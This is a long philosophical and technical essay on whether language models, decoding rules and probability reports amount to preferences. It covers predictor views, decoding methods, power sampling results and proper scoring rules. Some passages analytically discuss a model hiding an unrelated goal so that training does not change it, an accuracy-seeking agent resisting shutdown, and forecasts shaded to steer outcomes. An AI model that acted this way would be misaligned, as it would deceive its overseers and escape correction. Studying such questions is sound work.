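*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several possibilities for what a very capable language model might be internally, all of which could produce good predictions during training. It might be a predictive model of the world, an agent that tries to maximize its long-run accuracy, or an agent with an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, that predicts well only so that training doesn't change that goal.

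They compare a predictor with a paperclip agent by what each tracks and how it produces an output from it. A predictor tracks what they call a camera, which for a language model is the whole process that collected the training text, from events in the world to web pages to the filtered corpus. It predicts what this camera will probably show next and outputs that prediction. A prompt is evidence about the world the camera is recording. If the text mentions that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model infers that the treasure was there yesterday. The paperclip agent's "camera" counts paperclips, and the agent selects the output it expects to lead to the most of them.

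The predictor view is then a claim about how the function computes its answer. This is a stronger claim than one about which utility functions fit the outputs, because two systems could agree on every training text and still compute their answers differently. Hubinger and colleagues write that an aligned agent would avoid building a harmful AI because that would be bad, whereas a prediction model "doesn't care". But the claim is hard to check. They treat it as a plausible assumption about large pretrained models and think confirming it would take tools for inspecting a network's internal workings.

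A desire to predict well is an especially tempting preference to attribute to a predictor. In *FAQ*, porby distinguishes this desire from merely predicting well by asking whether the system makes some predictions in order to improve later ones. Suppose the text that follows "help" is hard to predict and the text that follows "rain" is easy. A system that wanted to be right as often as possible might shift its probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 so that the easier text comes up more often.

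Prediction training discourages a model from favoring words that would make later text easier to predict. Favoring them raises the average loss on the current word, and it can't make later words easier because the training text is fixed. If developers instead used reinforcement learning and rewarded the total number of correct predictions over a whole episode, favoring such words could increase the reward. janus similarly argues that an agent that valued correct prediction should want easier text, want to improve itself and resist being shut down, and that prediction training rewards none of this.

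These are good reasons to expect that a base model has no desire to predict. But they concern training, and porby agrees that a network needn't acquire internal values that match its loss function. He thinks the match is likely here because log loss scores every token, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

### Preference as a broken symmetry

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a more recent account, defines preference by contrast with prediction. It divides agency into three components, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions available to a system, so a weighing scale has very few and a language model with internet access has many. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Goal-directedness is the capacity to have preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that fits them. A system can therefore be highly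 intelligent and have no preferences.

They define a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine does this because it prefers winning to losing, although nothing in the rules of chess makes winning better. Their other example, a classifier, is closer to a language model. A classifier trained with log loss has no preference among its classes, because its objective follows naturally from making observations, but it would have one if its developers gave one class double weight.

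If the developers count every loss on "rain" twice in the drought prompt, the best output changes from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. We get these numbers by doubling the first probability and dividing all three by their new sum. This is the KL tilt of the original distribution with a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, for "rain". So in this case the broken symmetry is the same as a non-zero reward relative to the data distribution, and an accurate base model has no preference because its reward is zero everywhere.

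The developers could have obtained the same probabilities without changing the loss, by duplicating every text that continues with "rain". The two models would be identical, but only the one trained with the changed loss would depart from its corpus. Fornasiere and colleagues allow for this by saying that a language model isn't goal-directed relative to its training corpus. That qualification matters because developers do filter and rebalance their corpora. A distribution has a preference in this sense only relative to a baseline, which someone has to choose.

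The example also has little to do with preferences about the world. The alteration breaks a symmetry between words by making the model write "rain" more often, but nothing in the model's training depends on what happens after it writes the word. A developer may have made this change because of some wish about the world, but that wish would be the developer's.

### What the definition has to exclude

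A questioner in *FAQ* raises half of the triviality problem. For any agent, including one that plainly has goals, we can write a utility function that values only the mapping from inputs to outputs, so the existence of such a function can't make a system goal agnostic. porby agrees, and answers that a system is goal agnostic if no description that gives it unconditional preferences about the world fits it.

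Shah's recipe also yields a preference about the external world that doesn't vary with the prompt. The words a computer prints are events in the world, so the recipe yields a preference for histories in which the computer prints what its program specifies. If we allow such preferences, nothing is goal agnostic, and even a rock has an unconditional preference for histories in which it lies where it does.

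Forbidding outcomes that mention the system's own output would help, but it isn't enough. Every output leaves traces, such as a changed file or a reader's memory, and we could attach the utilities to those instead. The outcomes therefore have to be fairly coarse, like "white wins" or "it rains this week".

The ranking of these outcomes also has to stay the same from prompt to prompt. This restriction needs care, because a ranking can mention the situation and still be an ordinary preference, such as "win whichever game this is". A list with a separate clause for each of a billion prompts also mentions the situation, but it only restates the mapping as a ranking of worlds, and it differs from the ordinary preference mainly in length.

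So the definition depends on simplicity, which the words "best described" have to express. porby explains that the utility function over the mapping should be among the simplest descriptions of the system. With these restrictions, the claim is that no short ranking of coarse outcomes predicts the system's outputs better than the assumption that the system is predicting. This could be false if, for example, a model gave slightly too much probability to happy endings in war reports, legal letters and recipes. A simple preference for happy endings would then explain errors that the assumption doesn't.

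This makes the definition usable but also changes it, because porby calls the absence of unconditional preferences all-or-nothing, whereas one description can be simpler or more accurate than another by any amount. It is also unclear how to measure the length of a description. "It matches its training text" is short only because it points to an enormous corpus instead of reproducing it. If rival descriptions may do the same, "it wants what the people in the corpus want" is just as short, and we can reject it only because it predicts badly. For example, it wouldn't lead anyone to expect the villain's plan to fail. Researchers have proposed formal measures for such comparisons, but they rely on further assumptions.

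### A predictor of one person

Suppose a model perfectly predicts what a particular woman would do in every situation. She has preferences about the world, and any description that fits her behaviour also fits the model's output. Does the model have her preferences too?

porby says that it does, or at least that it isn't goal agnostic. This is the consistent answer, since his definition concerns which descriptions fit, and it costs him the simple version of the view. The network and the loss function may be exactly the same as in a base model. If one system has preferences about the world and the other has none, the difference comes from the variety of the data, so prediction as such doesn't exclude preferences.

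*Simulators* distinguishes a simulator from what it simulates, which suggests that a network that predicts one woman perfectly does not have her preferences, just as the laws of a universe with one inhabitant would not have hers. But it is hard to say what the distinction amounts to in this case, because the model behaves exactly as the woman does, and to predict her in every situation it has to compute whatever her wishes contribute to her choices. A functionalist would probably say that the network contains her preferences, or copies of them, because something in it plays the same causal role. A mentalist could deny this, but the denial would rest on a theory of mind and not on the fact that the network is a predictor.

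A prediction is somewhat easier to distinguish from the choice it predicts when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the woman orders tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the rest, and she always knows which she wants. If the prompt contains no clue about today, a good model assigns tea a probability of 0.7 and coffee 0.3. Her preference this morning is definite, and the probabilities reflect a lack of information about it. As the prompt supplies more information, the probabilities approach 1 and 0, and the model's output becomes harder to distinguish from her choice.

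There are intermediate cases between training on one person's text and training on everybody's. porby considers a model trained on the output of another predictor whose prompts all call for strong chess moves. If the training also covers a wide range of other inputs and gives them ordinary continuations, he would still call the new model goal agnostic. If it covers only chess, the model could more easily have unconditional preferences, although he would expect it to imitate chess players rather than become obsessed with winning.

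Chat assistants are another intermediate case, because post-training gives a model one character to play in almost every conversation. porby suspects that assistants such as ChatGPT depart only slightly from the ideal. Hubinger and colleagues are less sure, and describe how training on human ratings might begin with a model that predicts a very helpful agent. Training could then remove everything except the part that works out how the agent would reach its goals, and use that part to choose the model's own outputs.

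## The view that preferences enter when text is selected from the distribution

A language model outputs probabilities but not the utilities that decision theory also requires. A natural answer for statisticians is that the utilities belong to the program that picks the text. On this view, the model's distribution serves as the beliefs, and the decoding rule determines what counts as good. Similarly, the walker with the umbrella can rely on a weather service for the chance of rain even if the service has no preference about getting wet.

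Someone who holds this view can agree with janus and porby that a predictor has no preferences about the world. But a chatbot is a model plus a decoder, and the decoder may rank texts even if the model doesn't.

### What each decoding method maximizes

Most decoders fit a single formula, which Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) set out in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*. At each step, the decoder replaces the model's distribution with a new distribution q, the one that maximizes

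expected score under q − λ × penalty on q

A token's score is its logit or log probability, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and some decoders also forbid certain tokens. With λ at zero, the best q puts everything on the highest-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. If the penalty is negative entropy, the formula is the familiar expected reward plus an entropy bonus, so q is the softmax of the scores at temperature λ, as Lee-Jenkins (2025) also proves in *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction*. (In a random utility model, temperature is the size of the noise instead.)

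Truncated sampling restricts which tokens can be selected. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling allows the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If "sunshine" has a probability of 0.95 after the bride's prompt, top-p with p at 0.9 allows only that word, but top-k with k at 2 still allows two. Sparsemax penalizes the sum of squared probabilities and can drop unlikely tokens without a preset limit.

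| Decoder | What it maximizes at each token | "rain", "clouds", "help" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Expected log probability + entropy | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Temperature 0.5 | Expected log probability + half the entropy | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 |
| Temperature 2 | Expected log probability + twice the entropy | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 |
| Greedy | Expected log probability | 1, 0, 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | As plain sampling, with two words allowed | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
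| Sparsemax, λ = 1 | Expected log probability − half the sum of squared probabilities | 0.76, 0.24, 0 |

The order in which an engineer applies the steps can matter. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) applies the temperature before choosing the top-p set. With a temperature of 0.5 and p at 0.6, this leaves only "rain", because the temperature has already raised its probability to 0.66. Choosing the set first would keep "clouds" too.

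Ji and colleagues conclude that these decoders are exact solutions to optimization problems, rather than the collection of ad hoc tricks that people take them for. The mathematics is right, but it's weak evidence of preference, because for any distribution q we can find a penalty that makes q the best choice, such as a large multiple of the divergence from q. The code for temperature sampling also just divides the logits by a number, without computing any tradeoff between entropy and something else.

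Every row of the table also uses log probability to measure how good a token is, so the utilities are the probabilities on another scale. But an outcome can be likely without being good, as when a doctor expects a patient to relapse.

Two other methods do compare texts with each other. One is beam search, an approximate search for the most probable whole text. With a width of ten, it extends each of the ten most probable partial texts with every possible token, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats until the most probable of these is complete.

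Best-of-n sampling draws n complete texts and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. In the running example, if n is 2 and the scorer is the model's own probability, "rain" is kept whenever at least one draw is "rain", so the program writes it 75% of the time, "clouds" 21% and "help" 4%. If the scorer instead ranks "help" first and "rain" last, the shares become 25% for "rain", 39% for "clouds" and 36% for "help". The scorer could be a model of human ratings or a program that checks proofs, so its ranking can come entirely from outside the distribution, which only limits the texts available to rank.

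### The most probable text

If more probable texts were better, a more thorough search would find better texts. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested this in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, using a neural network that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. They wrote an algorithm that always finds the most probable translation. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so the algorithm can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

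BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. Greedy decoding scored 29.3 and beam search with a width of ten scored 30.3, but exact search scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these failures largely kept its output usable.

If a good translation has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.012. If the model assigns a 2% probability to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable than this one, even though 98% of samples would contain some words. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was almost always empty for source sentences of more than 40 tokens. When they required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of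 the most probable translations were still less than half its length.

They write that the model "often prefers an empty translation", and regard this as a serious error in the model. Two per cent may well overestimate how often a translator writes nothing. But a defender of the selection view would say that the model only made a small error in estimating frequencies, and that the search turned this error into a judgment about which translation was best.

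A common remedy is to divide the log probability by the length of the text. On a subset of the sentences, this raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Stahlberg and Byrne object that the adjustment has no justification in probability theory. We should expect it to lack one if it expresses a judgment about what makes a translation good.

### Averaging an explicit utility

Minimum Bayes risk decoding keeps belief and value apart. For each text h that the program might write, it calculates

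expected utility of h = sum over all y of p(y) × u(y, h)

Here p(y) is the model's probability that the right text is y, and u(y, h) is how good it would be to write h if the right text is y. The program writes the h with the highest total. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) describes this as the rule that statistical decision theory prescribes. The MAP decoding in its title instead looks for the most probable text.

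Suppose someone wants to complete the sentence about the farmer with the word its author used. One utility function gives 1 for the author's exact word and 0 for anything else. Another gives partial credit. "Help" earns 0.7 if the author wrote "rain" or "clouds", since a farmer who prays for rain is praying for help. "Rain" earns 0.5 if the author wrote "clouds", and vice versa, but both earn 0 if the author wrote "help".

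| Word written | Expected utility, exact match | Expected utility, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| "rain" | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 |
| "clouds" | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| "help" | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 |

The program writes "rain" under exact match and "help" under partial credit, with the same probabilities in both cases. It chooses "help" under partial credit, even though that is the least probable word, because "help" is never badly wrong.

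A program can't sum over every possible text, so it works with samples. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) distinguishes the texts that could be output from those used as evidence of what the right output might be. Many programs use one set of samples for both, as *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) notes. They compare each sample with all the others and output the one with the best average score.

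If utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, a text's expected utility equals its probability, so searching for the most probable text is a special case of this rule. That search can select an empty translation because translations that nearly match also have a utility of 0. An empty translation would score almost nothing under a utility that counts overlapping words. Majority voting on mathematics problems is another special case, in which the utility is 1 if two solutions give the same final number.

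*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* also points out that a model may spread its probability over a vast number of translations. A thousand samples could then all be different, so their frequencies would not rank them. Average utility can still rank them, and in this case the ranking can't just restate the frequencies.

*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) defines the ideal decision as the one with the highest average utility over the texts that humans would write. The decoder uses the model's distribution to estimate that average. The distribution therefore plays the role of beliefs in decision theory, since better estimates should lead to better choices even if the utility stays the same. An engineer can also change the utility without changing the model. Because the two can vary independently, this decoder is the strongest example for the selection view.

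Unlike Shah's twitching robot, minimum Bayes risk decoding contains an explicit utility function and chooses the text that maximizes its expected value. But the function usually measures how closely two texts resemble each other, so the preference is about texts and not the world they describe. The preference also belongs to a few lines of code that someone can replace without changing the language model.

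### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Lowering the temperature favours likely tokens, but it doesn't necessarily favour likely texts. Suppose the opening token X has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three equally likely endings, while Y has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. Each text that starts with X then has a probability of 0.2, and the text that starts with Y has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks X, so it can't produce the most probable text, which starts with Y.

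A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the opening tokens and rescales them, which gives X a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. We could instead square the probability of each whole text and rescale those. The three texts that start with X then have weights of 0.04 each, or 0.12 together, and the text that starts with Y has a weight of 0.16. This gives Y a probability of 0.16/0.28, or about 0.57.

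The power distribution raises the probability of each whole text to a power α and rescales the results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe how it differs from temperature in the order of operations. Temperature adds up the probabilities of all the endings and then raises the total to the power, while the power distribution raises each ending's probability to the power before adding. The difference grows with α. When α is 4, X comes first about 84% of the time under temperature, and Y comes first about 84% of the time under the power distribution.

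Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the power distribution weights a token by its temperature weight times a factor for the text that could follow it. With α at 2, this factor is the sum of the squared probabilities of the endings, given the token. It is 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3, for X and 1 for Y. Multiplying 0.36 by 1/3 and 0.16 by 1 gives the weights of 0.12 and 0.16 again. Temperature leaves the factor out because it rescales the probabilities after every token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows from this that the two methods agree only in special cases, when the total rescaling is the same for every text. They coincide for the final token of a text because nothing follows it.

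So only the power distribution weights a token according to what can follow it. porby's test for a desire to predict well was whether a system makes some predictions in order to improve later ones. Training on fixed text doesn't give a base model a tendency to favour Y because its ending is easy to predict. A program that samples from the power distribution has that tendency even though it uses the same model, so the tendency comes from the selection rule.

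The tendency isn't always sensible. The three endings after X might all say in different words that it rained, while the ending after Y says that it stayed dry. The model then gives rain a probability of 0.6, but the power distribution with α at 2 gives it only 0.43. This is the same problem as with "yes" and "yeah", but with whole texts. Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids it if the utility treats the three endings as equivalent, but someone has to write that utility.

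### Karan and Du's experiment and its successors

Karan and Du asked whether selecting likely texts could replace reinforcement learning as a way to improve a model's reasoning. Sampling directly from the power distribution would require listing all possible texts, which is impossible in practice, so they revised drafts repeatedly. Their program writes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and compares the two versions. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the fourth power of each version's probability under the model, corrected for how likely the program is to propose each version from the other. With enough revisions, this procedure samples from the power distribution. Karan and Du used ten revisions for each block of 192 tokens.

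Their comparison was with models that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with answers a program could check. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
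| Graduate science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

Without any training, power sampling performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning, although it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. However, low temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained in mathematics. Power sampling's largest margin over reinforcement learning was 59.8 points, in programming with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That model had already been through post-training, and the extra reinforcement learning had lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

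Several groups have since looked for methods that need less computation. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor for the future by generating a few continuations of each candidate token, and they report that this is more than ten times as fast as repeated revision. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many texts in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. It matched or beat repeated revision in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

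Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these methods gets near the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 parallel texts, the final texts descended from only six distinct openings. They also compared Power-SMC with a simple form of best-of-n that copies the four most probable partial texts every 64 tokens. On competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the simple method scored 70.0% and Power-SMC scored 70.6%. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from keeping likely texts, and very little from the exact target distribution.

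To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on graduate science. The base version collapsed into very short responses, which looks like a milder form of the empty translations of 2019. Talwar and colleagues think that samplers that use less compute avoid this problem only because they fail to match the power distribution. Responses from Karan and Du's sampler had grown slightly longer, from an average of 600 tokens to 679.

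In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found another limit of Karan and Du's method, power sampling, when they tested it on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 problems, while greedy decoding solved 16.7% and 13.3%. With power sampling, 13.1% of responses ended in repetition, compared with 6.7% for ordinary sampling. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a rule that rewards probability may well favour it.

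These results fit the selection view fairly well. The engineers wanted correct answers and used probability as a substitute for correctness, which helped where likely solutions tended to be right. Karan and Du found that a moderate power worked best, and they acknowledge that maximizing likelihood need not maximize correctness. If the probabilities were the model's own ranking of answers, following them more closely would at least satisfy its preferences, but it is hard to see what preference a blank page would satisfy.

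### Plain sampling can act in the world

The view has more trouble explaining plain sampling, which adds no ranking. Suppose a program opens an irrigation valve whenever a language model writes "open", and the model gives that word a probability of one half. The valve opens half the time and waters the field, although the decoder has only drawn a random number.

A defender could reply that something can have effects without having preferences, as a coin does when people flip it to decide whether to water a field. This reply works for a single word. But suppose the prompt describes an engineer who is determined to save the crop, and the program keeps adding readings from the field to the text. A good model predicts what such an engineer would write, so the sampled words open the valve when the soil is dry, close it when the soil is wet, and start a second pump when the first fails.

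This system keeps the soil moist in a range of circumstances, even though its decoder still samples at random. If it has a preference for moist soil, that preference came from the prompt and from what the model learned about determined engineers. The defender could deny that the system has any preference, but we would presumably treat the same behaviour as evidence of a preference in a system with an explicit utility for moist soil. Or the defender could attribute the preference to the simulated engineer, but would then have to give up the claim that preferences enter only at selection.

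The view is partly right, because some kind of selection is necessary for the text to have effects. For example, a probability of 0.5 can't open a valve until a program picks a word. But this doesn't show that the selection also supplies the goal.

### Selection rules inside the model

Engineers also choose where to divide the distribution from the decoding rule. One system might sample from the model in the running example at a temperature of 0.5, while another might use plain sampling with a model whose probabilities are already that sharp. Nobody could distinguish the two systems by reading their continuations of the drought prompt.

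Talwar and colleagues deliberately moved part of a selection rule from the decoder into the network. The rule samples from the power distribution, which is a KL tilt of the base model with a multiple of the base model's own log probability as the reward, so ordinary post-training can aim for it. They kept half of the rule as a decoder setting by running the model at a low temperature throughout, and trained a small set of extra parameters to supply only the other half, the factor for future tokens.

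Reinforcement learning does something similar without a hand-written rule. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They generated text from the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. These substitutions also changed the text that followed, since the average response grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens.

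Some of the improvement came from how responses began. The trained model usually started with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Zhang and colleagues then kept that opening and used the base model's top choice wherever the two models disagreed, which gave 14.7%. This did not account for the full improvement, so training had added choices that sharpening the base model's probabilities at those points would not produce.

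*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) found that the power distribution also departs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain, and that these points tend to cluster. Both kinds of selection seem to act at similar points, but on these problems they don't select the same tokens there.

The trained model's probability for "Alright" is hard to read as a belief about how people begin solutions, because the base model had estimated that and opened in many different ways. We could call it a belief about how a successful solution would begin, much as Korbak and colleagues read a tilted distribution as a posterior, but that belief already includes a standard of success. An engineer using minimum Bayes risk decoding can change that standard by replacing the utility and keeping the model. If the model was trained by reinforcement learning, the engineer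 has to retrain it or add a second rule on top of the one it already contains.

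## Whether reporting a probability is choosing an action

Before a decoder picks any word, a language model has already output 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the drought prompt, and it could have output any other three probabilities that add up to 1. Developers score these numbers during training, so one could say that the model chooses a report and that the score is its payoff. A base model would then have at least one preference, for reports that score well, even if it has none about rain. Weather forecasters also report probabilities, and statisticians have worked out in detail how to score their forecasts.

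### Why the log score rewards honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecast a number that depends on what happens. The log score is the log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. If a forecaster believes the probabilities p but reports q, she expects a score of

sum of p × ln q over all outcomes

Her expected gain from reporting q instead of p is the sum of p × ln(q/p), which is the negative of the KL divergence of q from p. The natural logarithm of a number x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. The gain is therefore at most the sum of p × (q/p − 1), which is the sum of q minus the sum of p. Both sums are 1, so the gain is at most zero, and it is zero only if q equals p everywhere.

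A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report is the only one with the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test, such as one that sets the score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.5 and those of the other two outcomes are 0.3 and 0.2 expects a score of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38 if she reports honestly, and 0.5 if she puts everything on "rain".

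| Report | Log score | Probability of the outcome | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.03 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | −1.09 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1, 0, 0 | minus infinity | 0.50 | 0 |

The quadratic score doubles the linear score in the middle column and subtracts the sum of the squared probabilities. This penalizes concentrated reports just enough that an honest report has the highest expected score.

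The middle column also describes a familiar kind of training. If a program samples one word from the report and gets one point when it matches the actual word, its expected score is the probability that the report gave to that word. A developer who rewards a model for correct guesses, with no penalty for concentrating probability on a few words, is therefore using the improper score rather than a proper one such as log loss.

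Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a result by José Bernardo about the log score. Under some regularity conditions, any proper score that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome is the log score, apart from its scale and an added amount that may vary with the outcome but not with the report.

They also give a rigorous version of a general account that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1971. Suppose there are only two outcomes, rain and no rain. A report of 0.8 earns −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it doesn't, while a report of 0.5 earns −0.69 either way. Each report is in effect a bet with two possible payoffs, so its expected payoff plotted against the forecaster's belief is a straight line. An honest forecaster's expected payoff at each belief forms a curve. Savage's condition is that this curve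 bends upwards everywhere and that each report's line touches the curve at the belief reported. Someone who believes 0.8 expects −0.50 from the 0.8 bet and −0.69 from the 0.5 bet, so she reports 0.8.

### Reports as choices

In this picture, a forecaster picks a bet from a menu. She has options, a payoff and a single best option, which is most of what an action requires in decision theory. Gneiting and Raftery mention that Bayesian statisticians often call scores utilities. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Savage went further and used scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. On this approach, a person's probability for rain is the number she would choose to report if a proper score determined her payment, much as economists identify her utilities with her choices in a shop.

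Forecasters also sometimes have a reason to report numbers they don't believe. Meteorologists often rate a forecast by its skill score, which compares its average score with that of a reference such as the local historical record. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster can gain by shading her numbers, though for one common version the gain becomes negligible over many forecasts. If she can shade a number to get a better rating, then reporting it is an action.

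Even so, we can learn very little from an honest report about what else a forecaster wants. A proper score stays proper if we add any amount that depends only on the outcome. Suppose one forecaster is a farmer who gains a hundred points whenever it rains, and another is a bride who loses a hundred. As long as their reports can't affect the weather, both do best by reporting what they believe. If they have the same beliefs, they will report the same probabilities, and we couldn't tell from those probabilities whether either of them cared about rain.

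### Beliefs as answers to evidence

A forecaster can decide what to announce, but she can't decide what to believe in the same way. If somebody offers her a thousand dollars to announce a 90% chance of rain, she has a reason to announce it but no more evidence of rain than before. If a language model's probabilities are its beliefs, then calling them choices seems a mistake about what beliefs are.

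We can distinguish a human forecaster's announcement from the belief behind it, but it is harder to know what to compare a model's output with. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) has to assume that an AI system has explicit beliefs before it can call the system's reports honest or dishonest. For a base model, the most obvious candidate for those beliefs is the output probabilities themselves.

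The model also receives no payoff when people use it. Its parameters are fixed after training, so the drought prompt yields 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 no matter how much anyone would pay for different numbers. Mentioning a payment in the prompt might change the probabilities, but then the model would be continuing a different text.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because past rewards can produce behaviour that is aimed at something long after the rewards have stopped. A dog that learned to sit for biscuits still sits when its owner has none, and few people would say that it has stopped acting. The relevant question seems to be whether an output depends on what it would bring about, and we can only test that in cases where the report affects the world.

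### Believing something false for the sake of accuracy

Philosophers have studied such cases too, because some of them evaluate beliefs as if they were choices. In epistemic decision theory, the best degrees of belief are those that maximize accuracy. This explains some ordinary rules of rationality rather well. Suppose a man believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and also to degree 0.6 that it won't. Whichever happens, his squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. Believing each to degree 0.5 would have given him a total of 0.50 whether or not it rained, so his beliefs are certain to be less accurate than they could have been.

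In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves presented cases in which this approach seems to give bad advice. In the best known, Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child in front of her. There are more children in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. The chance that each of them will come out depends on how confident she is that there is a child in front of her. It falls steadily from one, if she is certain that there isn't, to one half, if she is certain that there is.

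Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse. If Emily believes what she sees, she has no error about the child in front of her, but she can do no better than assign probability 0.5 to each of the other ten coming out. Her squared error is 0.25 for each of them, or 2.5 in total. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, she has an error of 1 about that child and none about the other ten, because she can predict them perfectly. Her total is then only 1, so to minimize total error she should disbelieve what she sees.

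The log score makes complete disbelief infinitely bad, but it doesn't remove the problem. If Emily assigns probability 0.1 to there being a child in front of her, each of the other children has a 0.95 chance of coming out. Her expected total score is then about −4.3, which is higher than the −6.9 she would expect if she fully believed what she sees.

Almost everyone thinks Emily would be irrational to do this. Switching to a theory that counts only the effects an act causes won't help, because her belief does cause the children to come out. A more promising reply is to judge a belief by how well it fits the world while holding the world fixed, so that its effects don't count in its favour. Emily should then believe the child is there, whatever the other ten are going to do. But a theory with this restriction no longer treats believing as an ordinary choice, since we normally choose acts for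 what they bring about.

Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, think that philosophers have conflated two projects under one name. They argue that the nearly universal requirement that a measure of accuracy be proper cannot be true in epistemic decision theory as they think we should understand it. Whether or not they are right, the requirement looks odd as a rule about an agent's values. If someone simply values giving a high probability to what happens, the improper score describes what she values, and it's not obvious why she would have to value something else.

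### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Emily's case needs mind-reading children and eleven beliefs. A single published forecast is enough to raise the same problem. Suppose a newspaper prints a probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and some readers withdraw their money when the number is high. If the paper prints q, let the true chance of a run be

0.1 + 0.8 × q

A report is calibrated here if the printed number equals the true chance. Setting q equal to 0.1 + 0.8q gives 0.2q = 0.1, so the only calibrated report is 0.5.

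The expected log score of a report is the true chance times ln q, plus the chance of no run times ln(1 − q).

| Printed q | True chance | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.58 |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | −0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.51 |

A forecaster who wants the best score will report about 0.96 or about 0.04. Either report is wrong by around nine percentage points, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which improves her score by more than the error lowers it. A report of 0.5 would be exactly right, but it would leave the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss.

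We can now distinguish someone who reports what she believes from someone who chooses the report with the best payoff. The proof that the log score rewards honest reporting held p fixed while q varied. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, though few papers state it as openly as John McCarthy did in 1956, when he listed as a premise that the forecaster could not influence the event.

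When a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecaster's preferences about that outcome can also affect the forecast. The farmer who gained a hundred points for rain had no reason to distort his forecast, because it couldn't affect the weather. But a forecaster who gains even slightly from a bank run will publish a probability near 1 rather than one near 0, although the two would otherwise score the same.

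### What Oesterheld and colleagues prove

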